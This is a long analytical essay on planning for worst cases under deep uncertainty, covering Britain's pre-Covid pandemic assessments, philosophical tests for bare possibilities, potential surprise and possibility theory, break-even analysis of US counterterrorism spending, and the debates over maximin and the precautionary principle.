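Before Covid, the classified assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic in which half the population fell ill. The other was an outbreak of a new disease, modelled on the SARS epidemic of 2002 to 2003, which infected about 8,000 people worldwide before health officials contained it.

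| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from a new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid contributed to the deaths of more than 225,000 people in the UK. That is more than a thousand times the death toll in the new-disease scenarios of 2014 and 2019, but less than a third of the toll in the influenza scenarios. The planners had imagined a disaster worse than Covid, but this helped them less than one might expect.

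In its 2016 assessment, which the Covid inquiry later made public, the Cabinet Office (2024) assumed that countermeasures against influenza would not work. In the 2019 assessment, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would be enough to control a new disease. Neither assumption gave anyone a reason to build a large system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected. Emma Reed, a health department official whose job included pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that she knew of no conversations about border closures or mass quarantine.

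The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the absence of a coronavirus pandemic from the assessments "a fundamental error". SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had shown that such a pandemic was foreseeable. The Inquiry also found that officials had thought too little about how an emergency, or the government's response to it, can lead to other emergencies. A government board later noted that lockdown partly accounted for a 25 per cent fall in national output between February and April 2020, and that the assessment of pandemic risk had not included this.

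The omission arose when officials chose how bad a new disease could reasonably be, and the minimum likelihood was probably not to blame. Two dangerous coronaviruses had appeared within about ten years, so the chance of a third causing a pandemic could hardly have been below 1 in 100,000. In 2013 an expert committee had advised that an outbreak was likely but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The health department used the SARS figures anyway, and the 2016 assessment described sustained spread in the UK as "unlikely", an unquantified judgement that removed the pandemic from the scenario.

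Even when officials had a probability, they could attach it to the wrong event. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put the yearly chance of a flu pandemic at 3 per cent, because there had been three in the twentieth century. It put deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. A reader who multiplied the two would expect 22,500 deaths a year. But the deadliest of the three pandemics killed about 228,000 people in Britain, so the chance of one that kills 750,000 must be much lower than 3 per cent.

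Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that no government could plan for everything. Her government relied on building capabilities it could adapt quickly, and she said it lacked the staff to develop several pandemic scenarios. Her point is serious, since three scenarios for each of 87 risks would make 261, but the government did not need equal detail for all of them. The inquiry's scientific witnesses recommended considering every route by which a disease can spread. There are few such routes, and considering them does not require predicting the next virus.

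The inquiry also agreed with a 2021 review by the Royal Academy of Engineering that likelihood should not be the main guide to priorities, because officials often cannot estimate it with confidence. This is close to Clarke's view. Mark Sedwill, who was head of the civil service in early 2020, said in evidence that the government was slow to act because it focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was, as Civil Service World reported in *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

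The government has since changed the pandemic scenario more than the method. The new register includes a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, with a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* covers different routes of transmission, including insects, but it still quotes a single worst case from the 2025 register, in which a respiratory disease spreads with no effort to slow it and kills 840,000 people. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), a new and more detailed survey, likewise gives each hazard one reasonable worst case.

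Ministers said in January 2025 that they had reviewed how they assess risk and brought in more outside experts. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), as updated that July, lists the recommendation for simpler committees as closed, but not the one on risk assessment. Ministers also avoided creating an independent statutory body, which the inquiry's chair considered her most important proposal, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

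### Setting a limit without probability

The AEC's distance formula came closest to avoiding probability. The engineers assumed a release and kept the public at a distance, although they still had to decide how much radiation was acceptable. They could have kept the rule if someone had been willing to pay for the land. A large modern reactor, producing about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need 17 miles of empty land in every direction.

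Other hazards also have physical limits. A freight car cannot leak more chlorine than it carries, and a reservoir cannot release more water than it holds. A town below a small dam might be able to plan for the loss of the whole reservoir. In a pandemic, the worst case is the death of everyone, and no health service can prepare for that. Planners who cannot prepare for the physical worst case have to choose a lower limit, and the usual reason for ignoring anything worse is that it is unlikely. They could instead spend until the money runs out, but a government with both dams and hospitals to protect would still need some way to divide the money.

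It is better to state the judgement openly. A critic can test a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 with simple arithmetic, as above, but can do little with the word "credible". A precise number can also make people more confident than the evidence allows, as WASH-1400 shows. A range, or a frank statement that the experts could not agree, would have been more honest in 1975 and more useful to the health department in 2013.

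Any limit that a planner can afford to build for may be exceeded, so someone should also ask what happens just beyond it. The inquiry recommended scenarios "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case" for this reason. Two dams built for the same maximum flood can leave people downstream in very different danger, because water flowing over the top of an earth dam can wash it away within hours, while a concrete dam may survive.

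## When a bare possibility deserves attention

Nearly all the limits on worst cases for nuclear plants, dams and Britain's risk register depended on someone's opinion of what was likely. Several philosophers and economists have looked for ways to sort possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Their methods are most useful for dangers with no record, such as the side effects of a technology nobody has built yet.

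### Shown possible, ruled out, or neither

The philosopher Gregor Betz, who follows Clarke's terminology, sorts scenarios by comparing them with what people already know. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), he calls a possibility "verified" if someone has shown that it is consistent with that knowledge, and "falsified" if someone has shown that the knowledge rules it out. Verifying a possibility does not mean showing that it will happen. People have described many scenarios that nobody has verified or falsified.

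In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that, if emissions stayed high, the sea would probably rise by between 0.52 and 0.98 metres by 2100. A rise of 0.7 metres therefore counts as shown possible, at least for anyone who trusts the models. A rise of 100 metres is ruled out, because melting all the ice on earth would raise the sea by only about 70 metres.

A sea-level rise of 2 metres by 2100 is neither. It would probably require part of the Antarctic ice sheet to collapse quickly. Floating shelves hold back some of the ice on land. If warming destroyed them, it might expose tall ice cliffs, which could fall and expose more cliffs behind them. In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023), Katzav discusses a 2016 simulation in which this process helped Antarctica add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. But in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic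 possibilities in climate science* (2025), Katzav considers the evidence too limited and conflicting to establish that such a collapse can really make a large contribution by then.

A coastal authority has to plan for the 0.7-metre rise and can ignore the 100-metre one. Nobody has shown that a 2-metre rise can happen, so the authority should not tell residents that it can, but it also should not build as though such a rise were impossible. It could give a sea wall foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later, and follow the research on ice cliffs. The IPCC's 2021 report placed rapid ice-sheet collapse under "deep uncertainty" but still discussed it. NASA explains that planners might want to protect something like a coastal power plant against it.

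People often treat an outcome as impossible when nobody has shown that it is possible. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, calls this the verificationist fallacy and finds it in the IPCC's 2001 report, which based its range of future sea levels entirely on climate models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. British officials made a similar mistake when they planned for a new disease that would kill about 200 people. SARS had shown that a small outbreak was possible, but nothing had ruled out a large one.

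Ruling out a disaster is also harder than it looks. Before physicists at CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the earth. A safety group replied that no consistent theory allowed such black holes to be stable and grow. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but objects that physicists might not have thought of the right theory yet. The group also argued that cosmic rays have struck the earth and much denser stars at higher energies for billions of years, and those stars still exist. This argument avoids Betz's objection because it is evidence against the disaster itself, whichever theory is right.

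Betz holds that showing an outcome is possible requires showing that it is consistent with everything known. Climate models contain simplifications that scientists know to be false, so he does not accept a model's result as proof of this. By his standard, even the 0.7-metre rise needs a further argument. Katzav objects that researchers often establish possibilities by checking them against only part of what is known, and that no study could check a prediction against all of it.

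The standard could also be too low if "possible" meant only "not known to be false", because planners would then have to consider far too much. Katzav imagines a six-year-old who worries that the child next door is hacking into a Minecraft world at night, while the computer is off. Nothing the six-year-old knows about hacking excludes this. Katzav therefore requires a possibility to be consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how the relevant part of the world works. In practice, anyone who wants planners to consider a disaster has to describe a mechanism that could cause it. The collapsing ice cliffs meet this requirement, although researchers still dispute whether they would collapse fast enough.

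### Precautions have worst cases too

People who agree on which outcomes are possible can still defend almost any decision by choosing which outcome to plan for. In 2015 an auditor reported to the German government that dismantling the country's nuclear plants would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion. According to Betz, the minister responsible concluded that this was enough, which was true only if the cost fell near the bottom of the range. An opponent could have chosen the top of the range and demanded twice as much.

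In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle but objects to strong ones, which require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health or the environment. He argues that a strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which has its own risks. If it tests new medicines for longer, some patients will die waiting for them.

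Paying for a precaution can itself cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein discusses a proposal to reduce arsenic in American drinking water at a cost of over $200 million a year. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would lead to more than 100 deaths a year. But some researchers estimate that every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death. On that estimate, the new limit would cause nearly 30 deaths a year and might prevent as few as six. Other estimates are one death per $15 million or per $50 million, which would mean about 13 or 4 deaths a year.

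Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) gives a simpler example. A new nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of electricity and descend into anarchy. Someone who asks only what could happen has no reason to prefer building the plant or not building it.

### Hansson's tests

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson does not think that all arguments from possibility are bad, though he accepts that people can invent an unlimited number of them. Almost any action, for example, could cause a conflict that ends in war. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), he imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, but the visitor should obviously listen.

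Hansson proposes two tests to separate warnings like this from empty ones. One, the test of alternative effects, is to check whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. People who feared nanotechnology warned that it could produce insect-sized flying robots for military attacks. But governments might use the robots to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely. If the two effects are equally plausible and equally important, the original warning gives no reason to stop the research.

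The test of alternative causes is whether the harm could just as plausibly occur without the action. Critics also said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Any useful new technology could do that, including whatever researchers would work on if they gave up nanotechnology, so this is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

The warning about the pistol passes both tests. The visitor gains only a moment's amusement from pulling the trigger, and he is very unlikely to be shot if he puts the pistol down.

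The two warnings in Schneier's example are less evenly matched than he suggests. The warning of anarchy fails the test of alternative causes, because a country can run short of power even after building a nuclear plant, if the plant breaks down, and can avoid a shortage by building another kind of plant. The warning of a meltdown passes, because a meltdown requires a reactor. Sunstein's point about coal still applies to it, but deaths from coal smoke are well documented and researchers can estimate them, so the argument is no longer about bare possibilities. Hansson does not intend his tests to override evidence about likelihood.

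For warnings that pass the tests, Hansson suggests asking how serious they are. A danger deserves more attention if it is new, if it has no clear limit in space or time, and if it would disturb a complex system now in balance, such as an ecosystem. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) includes these questions in a longer procedure. Planners first look for possibilities that point in different directions, and scientists refute those they can or make them more specific. After applying the tests and judging seriousness, the planners look for a decision they could still defend in retrospect.

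### Where the tests fail

Hansson's tests depend on judging one effect "not less plausible" than another, which sounds like judging probability. He says he does not mean to bring probabilities back in, and that it is enough if nobody can tell which effect is more plausible. But this standard makes a warning easier to dismiss when people know less. Suppose a new chemical has a 1 in 100 chance of poisoning a river and a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving it from another pollutant. If nobody knows these figures, the two possibilities look equally plausible and cancel out, although the harm is a hundred times more likely than the benefit.

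Someone who rejects a warning can also invent an opposite effect. If the warning is that an experiment could destroy humanity, a supporter of the experiment can reply that it might lead to a discovery that saves humanity from an asteroid. Requiring a mechanism would exclude the least thought-out replies, but it would not help much with a new technology, where the warning may have no detailed mechanism either.

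Betz calls arguments of this kind "weak and preliminary", because they compare only some of the effects of each option and a fuller analysis will replace them. This seems right, since Hansson's tests are good at removing warnings that apply equally to every choice but cannot rank the warnings that remain.

### Measuring surprise

Some theorists have tried to rank possibilities by degree. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle began publishing his theory of potential surprise in 1949. In it, a person imagines an outcome and asks how much it would surprise them, given how they see the world now. On a scale from 0 to 10, an outcome that seems perfectly possible scores 0, and one that seems impossible scores 10.

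Derbyshire argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Risk Analysis, 2026) that planners should take up the theory again, mainly because no list of scenarios is ever complete. Analysts who use probabilities can add a category for everything they have not thought of, but they don't know how much probability to give it and tend to give it too little, as people did in the experiment with the car that would not start.

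Suppose a hospital's planners assign probabilities to the possible causes of its next power failure: 60 per cent to the grid, 35 per cent to the hospital's own wiring, and 5 per cent to everything else. They then discover a cause that they think deserves 20 per cent. Because the total must remain 100, they have to take at least 15 points from the grid and the wiring, although they have learned nothing new about either. Surprise scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, so the planners could add the new cause without changing the other scores.

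A probabilist could reasonably answer that planners can estimate the yearly chance of each kind of failure separately, as Britain's risk register does for its hazards, and that those figures would not have to add up to 100 per cent either. Derbyshire grants that this may be right, but replies that probabilities still direct attention to what people already know, whereas Shackle's question encourages them to imagine something new.

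That is a claim about how people think, and Derbyshire has some evidence for it. In a randomised trial published in 2025, he and his colleagues asked people for possible values of the factors behind a scenario. Those asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme answers than those asked for values that were "extreme, yet still probable". Derbyshire says this was not a direct test of Shackle's theory, and more extreme answers are not necessarily more accurate. But a group that keeps returning to ordinary events, as the Finnish participants did, could easily try asking for surprising values.

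Shackle also theorized that when people choose, they judge each option by the possible loss and the possible gain that most hold their attention, given the size of each and how surprising it would be. An investor might focus on losing $10,000, with a surprise of 3, and on gaining $25,000, with a surprise of 4, and then compare this pair with the pair for another investment.

Derbyshire thinks this approach might have led Britain to impose a strict quarantine at the start of the Covid pandemic, when ministers instead waited for models that relied on poor early data. He cites an estimate that acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. But a quarantine also causes a striking loss, in jobs and output, and Derbyshire acknowledges that Shackle never explained how to compare losses measured in different units. He suggests that decision-makers rank their objectives and consider them in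 order. Their decision would then depend mostly on the ranking.

### Calculating with possibilities

Lotfi Zadeh, the mathematician who invented fuzzy sets, founded a formal theory of possibility in 1978, and the French computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it. Each outcome gets a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). At least one outcome must score 1, because something has to happen. The scale runs opposite to Shackle's, so a possibility of 0.2 corresponds roughly to a surprise of 8.

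Suppose engineers give possibility scores to three outcomes for a river next winter: it stays within its banks (1), floods only the road (0.7), or floods both the road and the hospital (0.2). These scores add up to 1.9, so they cannot be probabilities. The possibility of an event is the highest score among the outcomes in which it happens. Its necessity, which measures how certain the engineers' knowledge makes it, is 1 minus the possibility that it does not happen.

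| Event | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| The river stays within its banks | 1 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| There is some flooding | the higher of 0.7 and 0.2 = 0.7 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| The hospital stays dry | the higher of 1 and 0.7 = 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| The hospital floods | 0.2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

*What's the worst case?* (2019), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, explains that an event with a necessity of 1 is certain, while a necessity of 0 leaves its probability unconstrained. The engineers are therefore fairly confident, but not certain, that the hospital will stay dry.

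If the engineers later notice that a dam upstream could fail and flood the hospital, they can add this outcome with a possibility of 0.4 without changing the three original scores. The possibility that the hospital floods then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the necessity that it stays dry falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

Taking the highest score hides how dangers accumulate, which is a serious drawback for planners. If the hospital could flood in ten different ways, each with a possibility of 0.2, the possibility that it floods is still 0.2. With probabilities, ten independent dangers of 2 per cent each give a chance of about 18 per cent that at least one occurs. It is also hard to justify a score of 0.7 rather than 0.6, because no record could show which is right.

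Clarke does none of this arithmetic. He uses "possibilistic" informally, and neither the strengths nor the faults of the formal theory are his.

### Dethier and Katzav on extremes

Philosophers of climate science disagree about whether probabilities or possibilities better express great uncertainty about extremes. According to Katzav, Corey Dethier argued in 2023 that possibilists reject probabilities from climate models merely because the models are simplified, and that simplification does not make a model unreliable. Dethier also thought that possibilists say nothing useful about extreme outcomes. A scientist can take the results of many models, assume that the real climate behaves like one more result from the same group, fit a probability distribution to the results, and estimate the extremes from its tails.

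Katzav replies that he objects to the lack of an independent check, not to simplification. Scientists mostly have to use the models themselves to work out how much the models' known errors matter. Models can also share an error, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Around 2010, climate models could make a major system of Atlantic currents collapse this century only if researchers added about ten times as much fresh water as had probably caused past collapses. If all the models made the currents too stable, the real climate could not be treated as one more result from the group, and a probability distribution based on their results would be wrong in the tails.

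Katzav also argues that a low probability can hide a difference in what scientists know. They can reasonably give a low probability to a huge volcanic eruption this century because such eruptions are known to be rare. But they do not know whether collapsing ice cliffs can raise the sea substantially by 2100, and giving that the same low probability would make the two cases look alike. A probabilist could add that new research might change the ice-cliff estimate a great deal but probably won't change the volcano estimate much. Katzav answers that nobody knows how the evidence will develop, so nobody can put a useful upper limit on the ice-cliff estimate.

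Katzav has the stronger argument about models that share an error, but Dethier's complaint still has force for someone who has to build a sea wall. Using Katzav's approach, an engineer can learn that experts have proposed maximum rises of 1.5, 2 and 5 metres by 2100, and which of these deserve to be taken seriously. The approach does not determine how high to build the wall, and Katzav leaves decision-making to others. The engineer could use probabilities for the range the models cover well and list the more extreme outcomes separately, as the IPCC did in 2021.

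### Three invented hazards

Residents of a town fear that the reservoir above it will burst and put the whole centre under 10 metres of water. The reservoir holds 200,000 cubic metres, and covering the centre's 1 square kilometre to that depth would take fifty times as much, so planners can stop discussing that disaster. They should still calculate the flow down the one narrow street below the dam, because the water there could be deep and fast.

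A city plans to replace its bus tickets with a payment app. An opponent says the app could fail, stranded commuters could riot, and the riots could bring down the government. The warning has some basis, since a rise in metro fares set off weeks of unrest in Chile in 2019. But it fails the test of alternative causes, because the old ticket machines can also fail and the city can anger passengers by raising fares under either system. The city should still have a way to let people travel when the app is down, because stranded commuters are a problem even if they don't riot.

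A company wants to release an engineered bacterium that digests oil spills at sea. A biologist warns that it could spread and displace the plankton that fish depend on. Nobody has shown whether this is possible. Plankton can decline for other reasons, but this organism can displace them only if the company releases it, so the warning passes the test of alternative causes. The company's best argument for release is that the bacterium could save a coast from a spill, but that matters less than the possible harm. A spill damages a limited stretch of coast and people can clean up some of it, whereas nobody can remove an organism that is reproducing across an ocean. The warning therefore also passes the test of alternative effects. The danger is also new, has no clear limit and would disturb an ecosystem, so it meets all of Hansson's criteria for seriousness.

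The biologist's warning justifies keeping the bacterium in closed tanks of seawater until researchers know whether it can survive without oil and compete with plankton, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban. If the bacterium always dies within days without oil, the company will have a strong argument for a trial. If it thrives, regulators will know that the danger is real, but they still won't have a reliable probability to weigh against the value of cleaner coasts.

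## Weighing the cost of a precaution without a reliable probability

Regulators who cannot estimate the chance that an engineered bacterium will spread can still work out how high the chance would have to be to justify keeping it in tanks. This figure is the break-even probability, the likelihood of a disaster at which a precaution exactly pays for itself. The formula is

p* = C / (rL)

where C is the yearly cost of the precaution, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and r is the share of that loss the precaution would avert. If the disaster has a probability p each year, the precaution saves p × r × L a year on average, so it is worth buying when that amount exceeds C.

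Suppose flood defences cost $100 million a year and would halve a $50 billion loss. They would save $25 billion in a flood, so they pay for themselves if the yearly chance of the flood is above 0.4 per cent ($100 million divided by $25 billion), or one in 250. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1 per cent or 5 per cent can still agree to build. If their estimates run from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the calculation won't determine whether to build, but they will know that they need to work out whether the chance is above 0.4 per cent.

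The same arithmetic supports the complaint that the owner of the Fukushima plant should have protected its generators. A tsunami of that size may occur about once every 1,000 years. If the accident cost $200 billion and putting the generators on higher ground would have averted half of that, protecting them was worth up to $100 million a year. If such a tsunami occurs only once every 5,000 years, it was still worth up to $20 million a year.

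Break-even analysis removes the need for an exact probability, but planners still have to estimate r, the share of the loss that the precaution would avert, which can be just as hard. If the flood defences would avert only a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability rises from 0.4 to 2 per cent. The formula also gives every dollar of loss equal weight. A town that the flood would ruin can reasonably build the defences even when the probability is below break-even, just as a family pays more for life insurance than the expected payout.

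### American spending after 9/11

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, used the method to ask whether the increase in American security spending since 9/11 had been worth the money. They put the increase at $75 billion a year: $50 billion for federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments. They left out private spending, time lost in airport queues, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

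They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by 50 per cent, and that the new spending had cut it by another 45 percentage points. They consider this generous to the government, since passengers and crew, not the new airport measures, stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners in 2001 and 2009. The table shows how many attacks would have to succeed, if there were no security measures at all, for the extra spending to break even.

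| Type of attack | Loss from each attack | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small bombing | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | about 1 a year |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | $5 trillion | 1 in 30 years |

The article's summary claims that the spending would have to stop all 1,667 small bombings, but stopping 45 per cent of them, or 750 a year, would save the $75 billion. That is still about two a day, and the article concludes that the increase was excessive in almost every case.

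The method can also support security spending. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) applied it to the FBI's counterterrorism budget of about $3 billion. If the FBI cuts the risk by 90 per cent, it breaks even by dealing with one attack on the scale of 9/11 every 60 years, a rate they accept some people will find plausible. They also think hardened cockpit doors pass the test. They think air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's work, reduce the risk by a negligible amount.

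These comparisons are more useful than the verdict on the whole $75 billion, because a government can buy the doors without the scanners. The Department of Homeland Security rarely made such comparisons. When government auditors asked it to compare the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, it replied that the study would be too burdensome. It often ranked possible targets by adding up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences to up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. Mueller and Stewart point out that under this system a target that nobody will attack can still qualify for protection. Multiplying the two scores would have given that target a zero and removed it from the list.

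### What the critics dispute

Critics have mostly attacked a related claim, that terrorism deserves less attention because it kills fewer Americans than bathtub accidents. Mueller and Stewart answer several of their objections in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*. The objection that attacks may be rare because security measures work also matters for the break-even calculation. If it is right, the number of past attacks is a poor guide to how many there would have been without those measures.

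They reply by counting the plots by Islamist extremists to commit terrorism in the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017. Of the 124 they found, the plotters carried out 27 in some form, killing people in ten, and the authorities stopped the other 97. Most of the people in the foiled plots were amateurs, and they estimate that without the arrests the yearly death toll might have risen from 6 to 12 or perhaps 18. The count leaves out attackers who gave up before anyone noticed them. But a determined terrorist who avoided a guarded airport could still have attacked a shopping centre, and few did.

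That argument also raises doubts about r. The economist Darius Lakdawalla warned in *Comment on Cost-Benefit Analysis of Homeland Security Regulation* that some protection merely shifts risk from one target to another. Suppose guards reduce attacks on one building by 80 per cent, but three-quarters of the attackers they deter go elsewhere. The reduction is 80 per cent for the building's owner but only 20 per cent for the country, so the country's break-even probability is four times as high. Researchers at CREATE, a centre at the University of Southern California, developed a method that counts deterrence separately from making a target harder to damage and from limiting the harm. They demonstrated it on ways of protecting airliners from shoulder-fired missiles.

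The objection about rare, enormous attacks is harder to answer. If a few attacks do most of the harm, a list of failed amateurs is poor evidence of the average loss. Mueller and Stewart reply that tornado deaths also vary, by as much as twenty times from one year to another, and that people still analyse tornadoes sensibly. But by their own figures, terrorists killed 2,982 people in the United States in 2001, more than 350 times the average of about 8 a year from 2002 to 2016.

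A nuclear attack would affect the result most. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. The break-even rate of once in 30 years is only about 3 per cent a year, so anyone who believed Garwin and thought the spending nearly halved this danger should have approved all of it. No explosion happened in the next eleven years, and the chance of that was only 9 per cent if Garwin was right. The political scientist Graham Allison had predicted in 2004 that a nuclear attack on America within ten years was "more likely than not". No attack happened, but this is weaker evidence against Allison because his forecast allowed almost an even chance of no attack.

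However, the spending probably did not cut the nuclear danger by nearly half, because most of it went on smaller threats. If it cut that danger by 10 per cent, the break-even rate would be about one bomb every seven years. Mueller and Stewart reasonably say that people who fear a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing one.

Some critics would also give more weight to deaths from terrorism. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing them at twice the usual $6 million to $7 million. Doubling every loss in the table would halve the break-even rates, so the spending would break even at about 17 attacks like London's each year instead of 33. The conclusion would still hold, though it might not if the losses were multiplied by ten. Opinio Juris' *Counter-terrorism and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2009) identified a deeper disagreement about whether a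 country can go on the offensive against terrorists or can only guard its perimeter, which a calculation about domestic spending cannot settle.

### Three decision rules and one safeguard

Planners who have no idea how likely a disaster is sometimes use decision rules that do not require a probability. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 million, and a safeguard costing $70 million would cut that loss to $20 million.

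| Choice | Cost if there is no disaster | Cost if there is a disaster | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard | 70 | 70 + 20 = 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Do not buy it | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Under maximin, the planner compares the worst outcomes and buys the safeguard, because 90 is less than 100.

Under minimax regret, a planner chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, given what happened. Buying the safeguard leads to a regret of 70 if there is no disaster, while going without it leads to a regret of 10 if there is one. The rule therefore favours going without the safeguard.

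The safeguard costs 70 and would avert a loss of 80. Judged by expected loss, it is worth buying only if the disaster has more than an 87.5 per cent chance of happening (70 / 80 = 0.875).

With a single disaster and a single safeguard, each of the two rules that leave out probability leads to the same choice as assuming a particular probability. A maximin planner buys the safeguard whenever it costs less than the loss it would avert, as would someone certain that the disaster was coming. Dick Cheney's rule was to treat a 1 per cent chance as a certainty. A planner who follows minimax regret buys the safeguard whenever it costs less than half that loss, as would someone who put the probability at 50 per cent.

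Maximin therefore leads to reckless spending when a safeguard is expensive and only slightly improves the worst outcome. Even if the danger had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, a maximin planner would still pay 79 to save an average of 0.00008. A government that followed maximin and faced ten dangers like the one in the table, each with a 1 per cent chance, would spend 700 on safeguards to save an average of 8. That money would not be available for other uses. For example, Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition programmes could save over 1.5 million lives.

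The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder rule in 1989. The planner takes a range of probabilities that seem credible, works out each option's highest expected loss within that range, and chooses the option for which that loss is lowest. If experts put the chance of the disaster between 1 and 10 per cent, the planner uses 10 per cent and pays at most 8 for the safeguard. This is cautious without treating the disaster as certain, but it requires the experts to agree on a range.

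Looking for a better safeguard may be more productive than arguing about rules. If another safeguard costs 5 and cuts the loss to 60, the planner pays 5 without a disaster and 65 with one. The expensive safeguard costs more in both cases, so it is the worse choice whatever the probability of disaster.

### When maximin is reasonable

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known example against maximin. Someone in New York has a tedious, badly paid job and an offer of a very good one in Chicago, but would have to fly there to take it. The plane might crash, so under maximin the person must stay in New York.

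The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a bad general rule, and in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) he defends it only under conditions adapted from John Rawls. The people deciding must either lack reliable probabilities or have good reason to discount the ones they have. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner also requires that the threats be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the principle against an invented danger.

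The New York example does not meet these conditions because the chance of a crash is well known and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. The safeguard that costs 70 does not meet them either, because anyone who cannot accept a loss of 100 will hardly accept a loss of 90. Going without the safeguard also saves 70, which is a substantial gain.

Now suppose that the disaster would cost 10,000, and a safeguard that costs 5 would cut the loss to 20. The worst outcomes are 25 with the safeguard and 10,000 without it. Gardiner's conditions could well hold here, but a planner who uses expected loss would also buy the safeguard if the probability of disaster were above about 1 in 2,000. Maximin is easiest to defend in such cases, where the two rules agree even at quite low odds. They still give different answers about a danger whose probability may be far below 1 in 2,000. Gardiner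 then has to decide whether the threat is realistic, which seems hard to do without some rough idea of its likelihood.

Sunstein, the critic who named probability neglect, accepts much of this. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he proposes a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments should take special measures against a catastrophe even when they cannot reliably estimate its probability. He thinks they should at least consider the expected loss from unlikely catastrophes, including indirect harm such as the economic damage from public fear. He also allows some extra spending as a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance, and accepts maximin in some cases of deep uncertainty.

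But he insists that officials consider what precautions cost, choose the cheapest effective ones, and check whether any precaution creates catastrophic risks of its own. Clarke could accept nearly all of this.

### Stirling's defence of precaution

Sunstein also objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) replies that most versions of the principle do not forbid every option. He starts from the wording that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

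He finds four features in that wording. The principle applies only when the possible harm is serious or irreversible and the science is uncertain. It openly favours health and the environment over other interests, such as those of an industry. It requires more careful reasoning about what to do, but not necessarily a ban. It also applies to every option, including doing nothing.

Critics call the precautionary principle vague because it does not define "serious" or "irreversible". Stirling answers that no general legal principle works as a complete decision rule. Courts need more detailed methods to apply "proportionality", and regulators need them to apply precaution. Critics also call precaution unscientific because it favours certain values. Stirling replies that risk assessment depends on values too, for example when analysts decide how to weigh an illness against a death. Studies of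 the same technology can reach very different results because they use different assumptions.

He adds that established companies are usually in the best position to get their assumptions accepted as science. Concern about one technology can also help its alternatives, so he sees precaution as a way of steering innovation. A farmer who is not allowed to use one pesticide will look for another way to control insects, and manufacturers then have a reason to develop alternatives.

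This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, and it suits the search for a cheaper safeguard. But it treats the principle as a way to investigate a decision. After regulators have compared the alternatives and exposed the assumptions, they still need to decide how much to pay, and to judge whether a precaution is "cost-effective" they again need estimates of C, r and L. His suspicion of powerful interests is often justified, but it does not refute an argument that a particular precaution costs too much.

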